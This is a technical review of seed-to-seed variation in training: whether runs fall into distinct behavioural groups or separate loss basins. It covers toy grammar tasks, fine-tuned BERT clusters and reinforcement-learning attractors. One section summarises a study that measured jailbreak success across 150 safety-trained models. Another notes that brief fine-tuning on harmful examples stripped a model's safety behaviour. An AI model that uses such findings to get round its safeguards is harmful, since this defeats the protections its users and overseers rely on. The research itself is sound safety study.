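In the Qwen experiment, one group had failed at the task. A choice between two behaviours is easier to recognise when both solve the training task perfectly, as in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), where OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data. Models in this study classified strings of brackets. They could classify every training string correctly either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nest properly. The two rules disagree only on strings such as "())(", which the researchers kept for testing. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule. Transformers varied with their settings and seeds.

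The follow-up, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, describes the 270 transformers, which cover 18 combinations of depth, number of attention heads and weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), with 15 runs of each. All of them classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On the test strings, they formed a counting group, a nesting group and a small third group whose answers depended only on the first symbol.

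Some of this grouping comes from known differences in the settings used to train the 270 models. For example, one-layer models never learned nesting. Models with two or three layers learned either rule, depending partly on the seed, but with 15 runs per setting, the dip test needs about four runs in the smaller group to detect a split. The models in the third group may not have finished a transition. They all had one layer and were trained without weight decay, and similar models that ended up counting had often passed through a phase with the same scores.

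With weight decay, the outcomes clustered more tightly around the rules, although the rule it favoured depended on the model's depth. This may be because, without weight decay, models that already fit the data have nearly the same loss, so the loss landscape is almost flat. Weight decay would create minima in it by constantly pulling on the weights.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models to turn English statements into questions, using 50 random seeds for each mix of data. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so the question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "does". A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "doesn't". The question examples in training fit both rules. The models also had to copy statements, and the researchers varied how many of these had a clause in the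 middle. Such statements favour the correct rule.

Every run scored 100% on the kinds of question it had seen in training. On questions where the rules give different answers, the runs whose accuracy held steady during training ended at either 0% or 100%. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, some steady runs ended at 0% and others at 100%. Other runs, which differed only in their random seed, switched back and forth between the rules. Qin and colleagues say the distribution is clearly bimodal only when they exclude these unstable runs.

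Selecting runs for stability can favour the extremes, because the same shift in log-odds changes accuracy less near 0% or 100%. A shift of 0.5 takes a model from 50% to 62%, but from 99% only to 99.4%. Runs in the middle would therefore look less stable even if all the models drifted equally in log-odds. This can't be the whole explanation, because some runs were stable between the extremes. When the copied statements had fewer than five different sentence structures, the models memorised those structures and stabilised without consistently following either rule.

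*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* adds stronger evidence on the same grammar task. It tests the same 90% mix with 80 seeds and 600,000 training steps instead of 300,000, and mentions no exclusions. Most six-layer models reached 100%, some ended at 0%, and the dip test on the loss was again significant. Three-layer models formed a single group around 70%. Doubling the training time did not merge the two six-layer groups, so a late transition is a less likely cause of the split. It is still possible, because models on this task sometimes switch from the first-verb rule to the correct one long after mastering the training data.

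The unstable runs also count against a flat landscape. Training kept moving those models between the rules after they fitted the training data, yet other models trained with the same recipe stayed with one rule. The steady models kept their rule despite the constant small disturbances of training, which are a rough substitute for a pulse experiment. Together, the two grammar studies come closest of the work described here to showing two attractors, although only for a small network that learned a toy grammar from scratch.

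### What an outlier run is evidence of

A training recipe may also produce one group of similar runs and a few outliers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Test accuracy, internal representations and the course of training were mostly consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size.

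The researchers looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds. This rule is good at finding a single outlier but can miss a small cluster. If eight of the ten runs share one score and two share a lower one, the two lower runs are exactly two standard deviations below the mean, so the rule does not flag them. If three runs share the lower score, they are only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

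The two outliers were the only runs with sudden spikes in the training loss. The researchers also sorted every run's checkpoints into five phases, using statistics of the weights such as their overall size and variance. Normal runs at this size passed through the phases in order. The outliers entered one phase early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one, and they departed from the normal sequence long before their test scores fell. The two outliers do not form a convincing cluster, because their values in a regression of average accuracy on the phases are −2.80 and −0.57, while the other eight runs lie between 0.29 and 0.49.

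An outlier is evidence that a recipe can fail, but it indicates only very roughly how often. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from 3% to 56%. An outlier also does not show that training would return a model to the failed state. Here the loss spikes suggest that training broke down, whereas both grammar rules fit their training data perfectly. Researchers could restart an outlier from a checkpoint before the spike, using many different data orders. If nearly all the new runs recovered, the failure was probably an accident. If a sizeable share ended at the same low score and stayed there, a second attractor would become plausible.

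### Post-training with a handful of seeds

Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, report "bimodal seed collapse" in fine-tuning. They studied knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Their student had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to pick the right software function for a request about health care, insurance or fitness. They counted a run as collapsed if it scored below 55% on the 111 test requests. The table gives every score for five of their recipes.

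| What the student learned from | Test accuracy of each seed, sorted (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 75.7, 77.5, 83.8, 85.6, 85.6, 87.4 |
| Correct answers and the teacher's scores | 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1, 82.0 |
| Correct answers and a penalty for treating paraphrases differently | 52.3, 77.5, 80.2, 82.9, 85.6 |
| Correct answers, and the teacher's scores only where the teacher was right | 0.9, 83.8, 86.5 |
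| Correct answers, with the teacher's scores phased in from the fifth epoch | 79.3, 81.1, 83.8, 85.6 |

These results are not enough to establish two modes. With the teacher's scores added throughout, the results are widely spread, and the 55% line falls in the smallest of three wide gaps. The dip statistic is about 0.12, and the minimum for five different scores is 0.10. The paraphrase recipe has exactly that minimum, because one low run looks like the tail of a single group. With three runs, the dip is the same whatever the scores, so the test is useless for the recipe with the 0.9% result. Sumit and colleagues say that their runs show that collapse occurs but do not establish its rate.

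The 0.9% result is also partly due to how answers were scored. In 107 of its 110 wrong answers, the model wrote reasoning and then stopped before naming a function, so there was no answer to score. The low score reflects a real change in the model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure how well the model could choose between functions. The collapsed runs trained on all the teacher's scores instead named valid functions but confused related ones, such as returning equipment and listing it.

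Sumit and colleagues suspect that the teacher's signal interferes early in training with a part of the student that starts from random weights. They note that there were no collapses with the recipe that phased the signal in later, or with one that used only the teacher's ranking of the functions. But each recipe was run with four seeds, and if one run in five collapses, all four runs will avoid collapse 41% of the time. They say that chance might explain why another recipe had no collapses, but it might equally explain the results of the two they recommend.

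*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem with unfinished answers in a much larger model, which had 35 billion parameters and was trained three times with a low-rank adapter to reason in Greek. The share of responses that lacked the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across the three seeds, although all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and the length of their reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words. The differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. Three runs cannot show whether there are two groups, but the pattern resembles the Qwen split and the 0.9% run, where seeds also differed in whether the model gave its answer in the expected form. A response without an answer line gets no credit, so a modest change in this one habit can change a model's score substantially.

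In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to decide, at each point in a group conversation, whether to speak or stay silent. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a bonus when the model's written reasoning affected its decision. They ran three seeds with each reward.

To measure how much the reasoning's content mattered, they either kept its first half or substituted neutral filler of the same length, and counted how often the decision changed. The gap between the two rates is positive if the real reasoning helps to preserve the decision. With the accuracy reward, the gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs. With the bonus, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The average gaps for the two rewards differ by about 0.06, while the three accuracy runs alone span 0.18.

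A conventional significance test would have misled anyone who had trained only one model. Tested across individual decisions, the gap of −0.070 has p = 0.0015 and the gap of +0.110 has p below one in a million, although both come from the same recipe and have opposite signs. These p-values apply only to a particular trained model and don't predict what the next seed would give, which is why Mendi and Bent treat the training run as the unit of comparison.

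A change of sign does not imply two attractors, because the gap may have drifted. The accuracy reward put no direct pressure on the use of reasoning, and the rate of admitting failure drifted in much the same way in the experiments of Feng and colleagues. The narrower range under the bonus fits this explanation, but it too rests on three runs. There was also little training signal to keep the runs together. In about 15 of every 16 groups of sampled answers, all the answers earned the same reward, so the group produced no update. Only about 150 of the 2,400 groups in a run would have changed the model, and chance decides which ones.

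None of these three post-training studies used enough seeds for a test to detect two modes. Fine-tuned BERT classifiers fall into groups by the heuristic they use, but an important part of the evidence for this grouping comes from the shape of the loss surface.

### Refusals in 150 models

Models with similar average scores can still behave differently on individual prompts. In *PolyPythias*, runs that were identical except for their seed agreed only moderately on individual test answers. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals also vary between such runs. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The researchers started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, pretrained with three seeds on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same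 safety training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. They then sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models.

For each pair of models, the researchers computed the correlation between the rates at which the two failed to refuse each prompt, corrected for sampling noise. Two copies of the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. Copies of different runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered this only to 0.779. The random seed itself explained little of the difference between runs. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with the originals and with each other, because hardware and rounding had already made the runs diverge.

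The starting model is part of a post-training recipe, so most of this variation lies between recipes. Within a recipe, safety training produced almost the same pattern of refusals with both seeds. Two seeds per recipe would normally be weak evidence about a split, but here there are 75 such pairs. In every pair, the second run resembled the first more closely than it resembled a run from any other recipe. If even 2% of each recipe's runs had ended in a drastically different pattern, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one mismatch among the 75 pairs.

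The pretraining runs don't appear to form two tight groups either. If three runs fell into two groups, at least two would share a group, and models built on those two should correlate almost as closely as models built on the same run. But for the data set that the researchers examined most closely, all three pairs of pretraining runs gave correlations of only 0.793 to 0.833, so each run had its own pattern.

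Chang and colleagues measured which prompts a model refuses, using correlations that a uniform shift in how often it refuses would not change. The order of the post-training examples accounted for about 19% of the variance in the overall refusal rate across the 150 models. The models could therefore split into high- and low-refusal groups without changing the correlations, and two to four seeds per starting model are too few to detect such a split directly. The models also had only supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no reinforcement learning.

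## Separate basins in the loss surface

Researchers can group runs of the same training recipe by their behaviour or by their final weights. Comparing weights requires no behavioural test. If two runs finish in regions of weight space separated by a ridge of high loss, the recipe may lead to two distinct basins. The best-known example comes from 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, whose test scores alone would hardly have revealed two groups.

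### Losses along a straight line

Two models with the same architecture have matching lists of weights, θ_A and θ_B, so a researcher can blend them weight by weight:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from model A to model B. Every point on the line is a complete network with a loss L that the researcher can measure. If the loss doesn't rise along the way, the models are "linearly mode connected" and share a loss basin. The barrier height is the largest rise above the level that the two ends would lead one to expect:

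BH(A, B) = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B) ].

The table gives invented losses for two pairs of models.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, first pair | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Loss, second pair | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

For the first pair, the expected loss at the midpoint is 0.45 and the actual loss is 0.70, so the barrier height is 0.25. For the second pair, the expected loss is 0.50 everywhere and the actual loss never exceeds it, so the barrier height is zero. Yet the line crosses two dips with a hump between them, and each model sits on the outer slope of its own dip. The convexity gap detects the hump, because it is the largest barrier between any two points P and Q on the line:

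CG(A, B) = max over P and Q of BH(P, Q).

For the second pair, the expected loss midway between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 is 0.30 and the actual loss is 0.46, so the convexity gap is 0.16. For the first pair, no shorter stretch of the line has a higher barrier than the whole line, so the convexity gap equals the barrier height.

Barrier heights from different papers may not be comparable, because the definition can vary. *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the average of the two end losses from the peak loss on the path, wherever the peak lies. This choice makes no difference if the end losses are equal, but if they differ, even a path with no bump can have a barrier. For example, a loss that rises evenly from 0.40 to 0.50 has a barrier of 0.05.

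### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary test pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

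The models differed much more on HANS, a diagnostic set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words, so that "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor". On pairs where this shortcut fails and the second sentence is not a continuous stretch of the first, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest of these pairs, which only swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss surface has many local minima that are equally attractive to the model, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches.

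In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested the geometry directly on the same 100 models. They first took the five best and five worst models on the word-overlap pairs and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the line between each pair of models. Lines joining two good models or two bad models crossed no high barriers, but lines joining a good model to a bad one did. This was unexpected because work on image classifiers had suggested that models fine-tuned from one pretrained network all end in the same loss basin.

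They then devised the convexity gap and computed it for every pair of models, using 512 examples and steps of 0.1 along each line. They divided the models into clusters of 88 and 12 with spectral clustering, which turns a table of pairwise distances into coordinates and groups nearby points. An algorithm set to produce two groups will always return two, so the table of gaps is better evidence. It shows blocks of small gaps when the models are sorted by word-overlap score.

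The researchers repeated the procedure on two other tasks. They fine-tuned 100 models to judge whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and 48 to judge whether an English sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The table below gives the clusters' average scores.

| Task and test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, word-overlap pairs (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
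| QQP, ordinary test (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, pairs with reordered words (F1 score) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary test (correlation with the right answers) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from new sources (same measure) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the clusters differ clearly in how they handle word overlap. Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words and the larger one as aware of syntax. Part of their evidence comes from a second shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies every complete clause within it. Under this assumption, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". The models that resisted this shortcut best tended to be in the smaller cluster, which the researchers take as a sign that those models had not learned to recognise clauses. The result is also evidence against the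 idea that the larger cluster is better at everything.

The two labels describe tendencies, though. A model that relied purely on word overlap would also make the clause shortcut's errors, since every word of the second sentence is in the first. Even the larger cluster averaged 30% on the word-overlap pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so most of its models also use the word-overlap shortcut, but less consistently.

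Researchers have long debated whether flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, where small changes in the weights raise the loss quickly, so sharpness is a possible explanation for the bad models. Juneja and colleagues measured each model's sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around its weights, and found that this predicted word-overlap accuracy much less well than cluster membership did. The convexity gap also worked better than barrier height. The absolute correlation between a model's position between the clusters and its word-overlap accuracy was 0.49 with barrier height and 0.65 with the convexity gap, even though the latter used half the usual number of examples.

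The behavioural scores alone would probably not have revealed the split. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored below about 16% on the word-overlap pairs, but if the larger cluster's scores follow a bell curve, about nine of its 88 models did too. With that much overlap, a dip test on 100 runs has little chance of detecting two peaks. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes grouping the models by score and by connectivity as essentially equivalent, which is too strong, because connectivity separates models whose scores overlap.

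The other two tasks give weaker support. On CoLA, the smaller "cluster" is a single model, which generalised best of all 48. On QQP, the clusters differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test.

### Movement between the clusters during training

Juneja and colleagues clustered the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to test whether models in the smaller cluster only needed more training to reach the larger one. Models from the weaker cluster that lay near the boundary tended to drift towards the stronger cluster. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, which led the researchers to conclude that the basins trap training runs. They add that early connections between models might predict the final behaviour.

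In the double well, states near the separator move away from it in both directions, but the QQP models drifted mostly one way. The one-way drift could occur if the clustering algorithm's boundary lies slightly to one side of the real separator, because a model just inside the weaker cluster would then already be in the other basin of attraction.

This is better evidence of attraction than a histogram of final scores because it follows the runs over time, but it is weaker than a pulse experiment. BERT's standard fine-tuning script shrinks the updates to zero by the end of training, which alone would keep a model in place. The clustering also locates each model only relative to the others. A researcher could test for attraction more directly by repeating the earlier experiment with prepared copies, starting from blends 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of the way from a model in one cluster to a model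 in the other.

### Other readings of a barrier

Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths from models in one MNLI cluster to models in the other along which the ordinary loss stayed nearly constant. Both clusters therefore belong to one connected region of low loss, even though the straight lines between them cross a barrier. The models in the middle of these curves did badly on the word-overlap pairs despite their low ordinary loss.

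Barriers can also arise between two networks that compute the same function. Let r(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and take a network with two neurons whose output is r(x) + r(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The input weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the two neurons changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the output unchanged. Halfway between the two versions, both input weights are zero, and the network outputs 0 for every x. This barrier comes entirely from the order of the neurons. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low-loss straight lines usually appear either between models that shared the early part of their training or after researchers have undone such symmetries.

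Juneja and colleagues checked for this with an algorithm that reorders the neurons of one model to match the other as closely as possible. The best match it found left every neuron where it was, which is plausible for models that all started from the same BERT, but they note that the algorithm may have missed a better reordering. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) supports this concern. Rotating a transformer's internal representations, like reordering its neurons, can leave its output unchanged. For independently trained language models with a billion parameters, the barrier was 4.60 before matching and 4.75 after matching the weights as closely as possible. It fell to 0.23 when Li and Shen instead searched for the transformations that most reduced the loss along the line between the models. A pair of larger models,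 with 7 billion parameters, kept a much higher barrier. So a barrier that remains after one matching method is not necessarily real.

Such symmetries make a barrier between two networks weaker evidence that the networks have learned distinct solutions. But they can't explain why the BERT clusters behave differently, because by definition they leave a network's behaviour unchanged.

Behaviour changes gradually between the BERT clusters. Models in the larger MNLI cluster that lay near the boundary behaved somewhat more like those in the smaller cluster.

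The clusters also differ in ordinary performance. On the ordinary MNLI test, the half-point difference between them is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. On QQP, the clusters are seven standard deviations apart in ordinary scores but only 2.4 apart in diagnostic scores, so the QQP clusters may mainly separate better-trained models from worse-trained ones. The researchers also measured ordinary performance and the convexity gaps on the same validation data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

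Perhaps the most awkward result for the basin explanation is that the distance between two models' weights predicted their behaviour about as well as the convexity gap did. At one extreme, the loss surface might have no separate basins, only a single round hill with the models around its foot, so that a longer line between two models passes through higher loss. Juneja and colleagues argue against this because distance and convexity gap are related differently within clusters than between them, although they concede that the division is not stark.

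Finally, the split depends on how the models are trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size and no clear clusters, and they did better on the word-overlap pairs. The clusters also mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the new classifier alone before training the whole network. That first stage has a single best solution, so every run entered the second stage with nearly the same classifier. Much of the variation that sent BERT models to different clusters therefore seems to have come from the classifier's random initialization. Ordinary post-training of a language model adds no such layer, so its runs may start much closer together.

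### Large language models

Most evidence suggests that fine-tuned copies of a large language model stay in the same loss basin. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for averaging models, calls the shared starting model the most important reason that such averaging works. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer indirect support. On 18 language models, they separately trained a low-rank adapter and a simpler one that only adds a fixed vector to each layer. The low-rank adapter's average shift pointed in a similar direction to the fixed vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.64 (1 would mean the same direction), against 0.06 for an adapter with random weights. But similar directions don't rule out a barrier between two runs, and comparing a few pairs of runs can miss a split. If 30% of runs were in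 a second basin, only 42% of pairs would have one run in each.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how large a disturbance it takes to separate two runs. They copied a model, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on identical data in identical order. In small image classifiers that started from random weights, changing a single weight at the very beginning was enough to produce a barrier. Pretrained models withstood far larger changes, but earlier and larger disturbances still produced higher barriers, including in OLMo, an open language model that they fine-tuned on school mathematics. However, on two of the language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the longest pretraining had the highest barriers, so the RoBERTa result doesn't establish a general rule that longer pretraining merges basins. They also found little or no relation between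 barrier height and the distance between weights in fine-tuned language models, which makes the round-hill explanation less likely in general.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, use "basin" in a different sense, for the region around a finished model's weights where its benchmark scores stay flat. They added random noise to all the weights and recorded the scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.0015 per weight left the scores for general knowledge and mathematics unchanged, at 0.76 and 0.84. The coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models tolerated more noise. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had no flat region, while the 32-billion model's was nearly twice as wide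 as the 7-billion model's.

Chen and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a wide basin of basic ability, and that alignment training then forms narrower ones near it for safety, mathematics and coding. They drew these landscapes only for chat versions of the models, since base models can't hold the conversations that the tests require, so this division between the two stages is partly interpretation. The flat floor also depends on the metric. When they scored the same kind of model by the probabilities it assigns to answers, the landscape was smooth and had no floor. A steep readout, like the logistic curve in the earlier example, therefore explains part of the flatness. They argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because within the flat region the model often worded its answer differently and still got it right.

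The region is wide in nearly all directions. Along the worst direction Chen and colleagues could find, however, every ability collapsed after the weights moved a very short distance. Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. A developer's own further training of Qwen2.5-7B moved the weights in a direction about as harmless as random noise, while ten steps on harmful examples destroyed the model's safety behaviour and left its other abilities intact.

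Their guarantee against damage from fine-tuning makes the contrast concrete. If a model scores p on average under noise of size σ, then moving its weights by a distance d leaves an average score under the same noise of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. For safety in Qwen2.5-7B, they establish that p is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score has already dropped to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038. Random noise of that same size, spread over some seven billion weights, moves the model by a distance of about 250. The model thus tolerates a random move tens of thousands of times longer than the longest one for which the formula guarantees even half the score.

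These results don't show how many behaviours a recipe can produce, because the method only adds noise to one finished model, without a second seed or further training. A wide flat region is compatible with one attractor, several, or none.

### Why a loss basin is not a basin of attraction

A loss basin depends only on the loss function. A basin of attraction also depends on how the training algorithm moves through weight space, including the size of its steps and the noise in its batches. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain how noise alone can keep a model in place where the loss is flat. Picture a valley with a level floor whose walls get steeper in one stretch. Let y be the position along the valley and x the distance from its centre line, with loss

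V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²,

where g(y) is the steepness of the walls. Along the centre line the loss is zero everywhere, so without noise nothing pushes the model along the valley. Noise of strength T keeps knocking it sideways, with an average x² of T/g(y). Up on the wall, the slope also points towards the part of the valley where the walls are gentler. Averaged over the sideways motion, the model behaves as if the floor had a height of

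½ T ln g(y),

and drifts towards the wider part. (The paper omits the factor of ½, which does not affect the argument.) In this model, the time spent at a given point is proportional to 1/√g(y). With one pair of walls the effect is modest, but a network has a great many steep directions and their effects multiply. If 1,000 of them are each just 1% steeper in the middle of a path than at its end, the model will spend about 145 times less time in the middle.

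Di Carlo and colleagues found curved low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers. The loss surface was more sharply curved farther from the ends of these paths. When they started networks partway along a path and trained them, the networks drifted back to the nearest end, even when this slightly increased the loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger steps, both of which add noise. To observe it, the researchers had to keep returning the networks to the path, because the networks otherwise moved away in other directions. The experiment therefore shows a restoring force along the path, but not that an unconstrained network would return to its old solution.

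This mechanism allows one connected region of low loss to contain several basins of attraction, so the curved paths between the BERT clusters don't rule out two attractors. A developer could also change the number of attractors by changing only the batch size or step size, which leaves the loss surface unchanged. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) adds that in narrow networks the set of perfect solutions can consist of separate pieces, and that different training algorithms provably end in different pieces.

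Loss basins and behavioural attractors need not match one to one. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons can lie in separate loss basins and still behave identically, so a single behavioural attractor may cover many loss basins. A single loss basin may also contain models that behave quite differently. For example, two models could have the same training loss although one admits failure three times as often as the other. If nothing in training constrains that habit, there may be no barrier between the models and nothing to return either one to its original rate if it drifts.

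All these measurements rely on the loss surface staying the same during training. It does in fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, but not in reinforcement learning, where each update changes the training data and therefore the loss surface.

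## How reinforcement learning can make two policies stable

A model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, so a run can lock into either of two behaviours, but only if the reward for a behaviour depends on how common that behaviour already is. If the rewards are fixed, every run moves towards the same behaviour, and the seed changes only the timing.

### The growth equation for two behaviours

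Suppose a model always shows either behaviour A or behaviour B. Let p be the probability of A, and let the return gap g be A's average reward minus B's. One simple form of reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each behaviour by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the two so that they sum to one. Each small step of length dt multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(g·dt), so the log-odds rise at the rate g. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

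dp/dt = p(1 − p) × g.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1, because a model that always shows one behaviour receives no rewards for the other.

With a constant gap of 0.5, p rises along an S-shaped curve, taking 4.4 units of time to reach one half from 10% and 13.8 units from 0.1%. The ordinary policy gradient contains the factor p(1 − p) twice. This doesn't alter the direction of change, but it greatly slows the growth of rare behaviours, so reaching one half takes about 27 units from 10% and 2,000 from 0.1%. Runs that start at slightly different frequencies can therefore switch at very different times, which can temporarily split them into two groups during a late transition.

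Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation of this kind for GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Their verifier, the automatic checker that sets the reward, makes random mistakes at fixed rates. The gap then always has the same sign as the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If this difference is positive, every run moves towards correct answers and the mistakes only slow it down.

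The gap can also change with p, for example g = p − 0.3. A then gets less reward than B and becomes rarer when p is below 0.3, but gets more reward and spreads when p is above 0.3. Both p = 0 and p = 1 are now attractors, with the separator at 0.3. If the sign change is reversed, so that g = 0.3 − p, A gets more reward than B only when p is below 0.3, and every run settles at a mixture with 30% A. Any claim of two stable policies therefore raises the question of what could increase a behaviour's relative reward as it spreads.

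### Three features in two dimensions

A neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with each other when they are active together. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that this interference can trap an agent in the worse of two policies, even if the agent always stores its features in the best way for the data it collects.

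In their smallest example, an agent chooses between two branches, S and E, and p is the probability of E. The environment then activates two of three features, and the agent must reproduce their values. After S, the active pair is equally often 1 and 3 or 2 and 3. After E, it is 1 and 3 or 1 and 2. The agent stores each feature as a direction in a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. Let o₁₂ be the overlap between features 1 and 2, the squared cosine of the angle between them, and likewise for the other pairs. Apart from a constant due to noise, the average error is o₁₃ + o₂₃ after S and o₁₂ + o₁₃ after E. Weighting these by how often the agent takes each branch gives the loss that it minimises when it fits its representation:

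L = p·o₁₂ + o₁₃ + (1 − p)·o₂₃.

An agent that rarely chooses E hardly ever sees features 1 and 2 together, so it loses little by giving them the same direction. At p = 0.1 this is the best arrangement, and it leaves S with no error and E with an error of 1 whenever the agent tries it. An agent that mostly chooses E gives features 2 and 3 the same direction instead, so E has no error and S has an error of 1.

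Let D(p) be E's error minus S's error under the best arrangement for a given p. D is 1 up to p = 0.38, then falls steadily to −1 at p = 0.62 and stays there. If E's reward before errors is 0.5 higher than S's, the return gap is 0.5 − D(p), and the growth equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)[0.5 − D(p)].

| Probability of E | Difference in error, D | Return gap | Drift, dp/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.045 |
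| 0.436 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 1.5 | +0.24 |

The separator is at about 0.436. An agent that starts at 40% ends up always choosing S and earns 0, while one that starts at 45% ends up always choosing E and earns 0.5. Both improve throughout training. The base advantage of E acts like the push in the tilted double well. Once this advantage exceeds 1, E yields a higher reward even under the arrangement that suits S, and the inferior attractor disappears. A third dimension would also remove this attractor, because all three features could then be perpendicular.

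Shi and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave this way. They trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and restricted the agents' representation to two dimensions. Some agents started with a low probability of choosing E and others with a high one. Only 4 of the 100 low-start agents ended up preferring E, compared with all 100 high-start agents. The high-start agents' final return was also 0.131 higher on average. With 64 dimensions, every agent preferred E regardless of its start. Varying the starting point is a direct test for two attractors, and the result fits them well. It does not show how often runs of a single training recipe would split between the two policies if only their random seeds differed.

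In a related experiment, agents started at exactly p = 0.5 with representations fitted to data from either S or E. All 40 agents in each group moved towards the branch their representation suited. Two models can therefore start with identical behaviour but in different basins of attraction.

Making the agent try E occasionally doesn't remove the trap, because the error on E still has too little weight to change the representation. Replaying stored data can remove it. If a fraction α of the fitting data comes from a store in which E's share is ν, then E's share of all fitting data never falls below αν. The researchers prove that the better action wins from any start that includes it if

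αν > (ε_J + ε)/(Δ − ζ).

Here Δ is the better action's lead when each action has its own representation, and ε_J is the smallest extra error that a shared representation can guarantee for every action at once. The small terms ε and ζ allow for imperfect fitting and imperfect estimates of the returns. In the three-feature example, Δ is 0.5 and ε_J is 0.4375, so with exact fitting and returns the condition requires E to make up more than 87.5% of the fitting data. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The growth equation shows that 43.6% is enough in this example, since the gap is positive whenever E's share is above the separator.

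These are small systems, not language models. Shi and colleagues also used replay and related methods to improve agents in simulated mazes and robots, but they say those gains do not isolate superposition as the cause.

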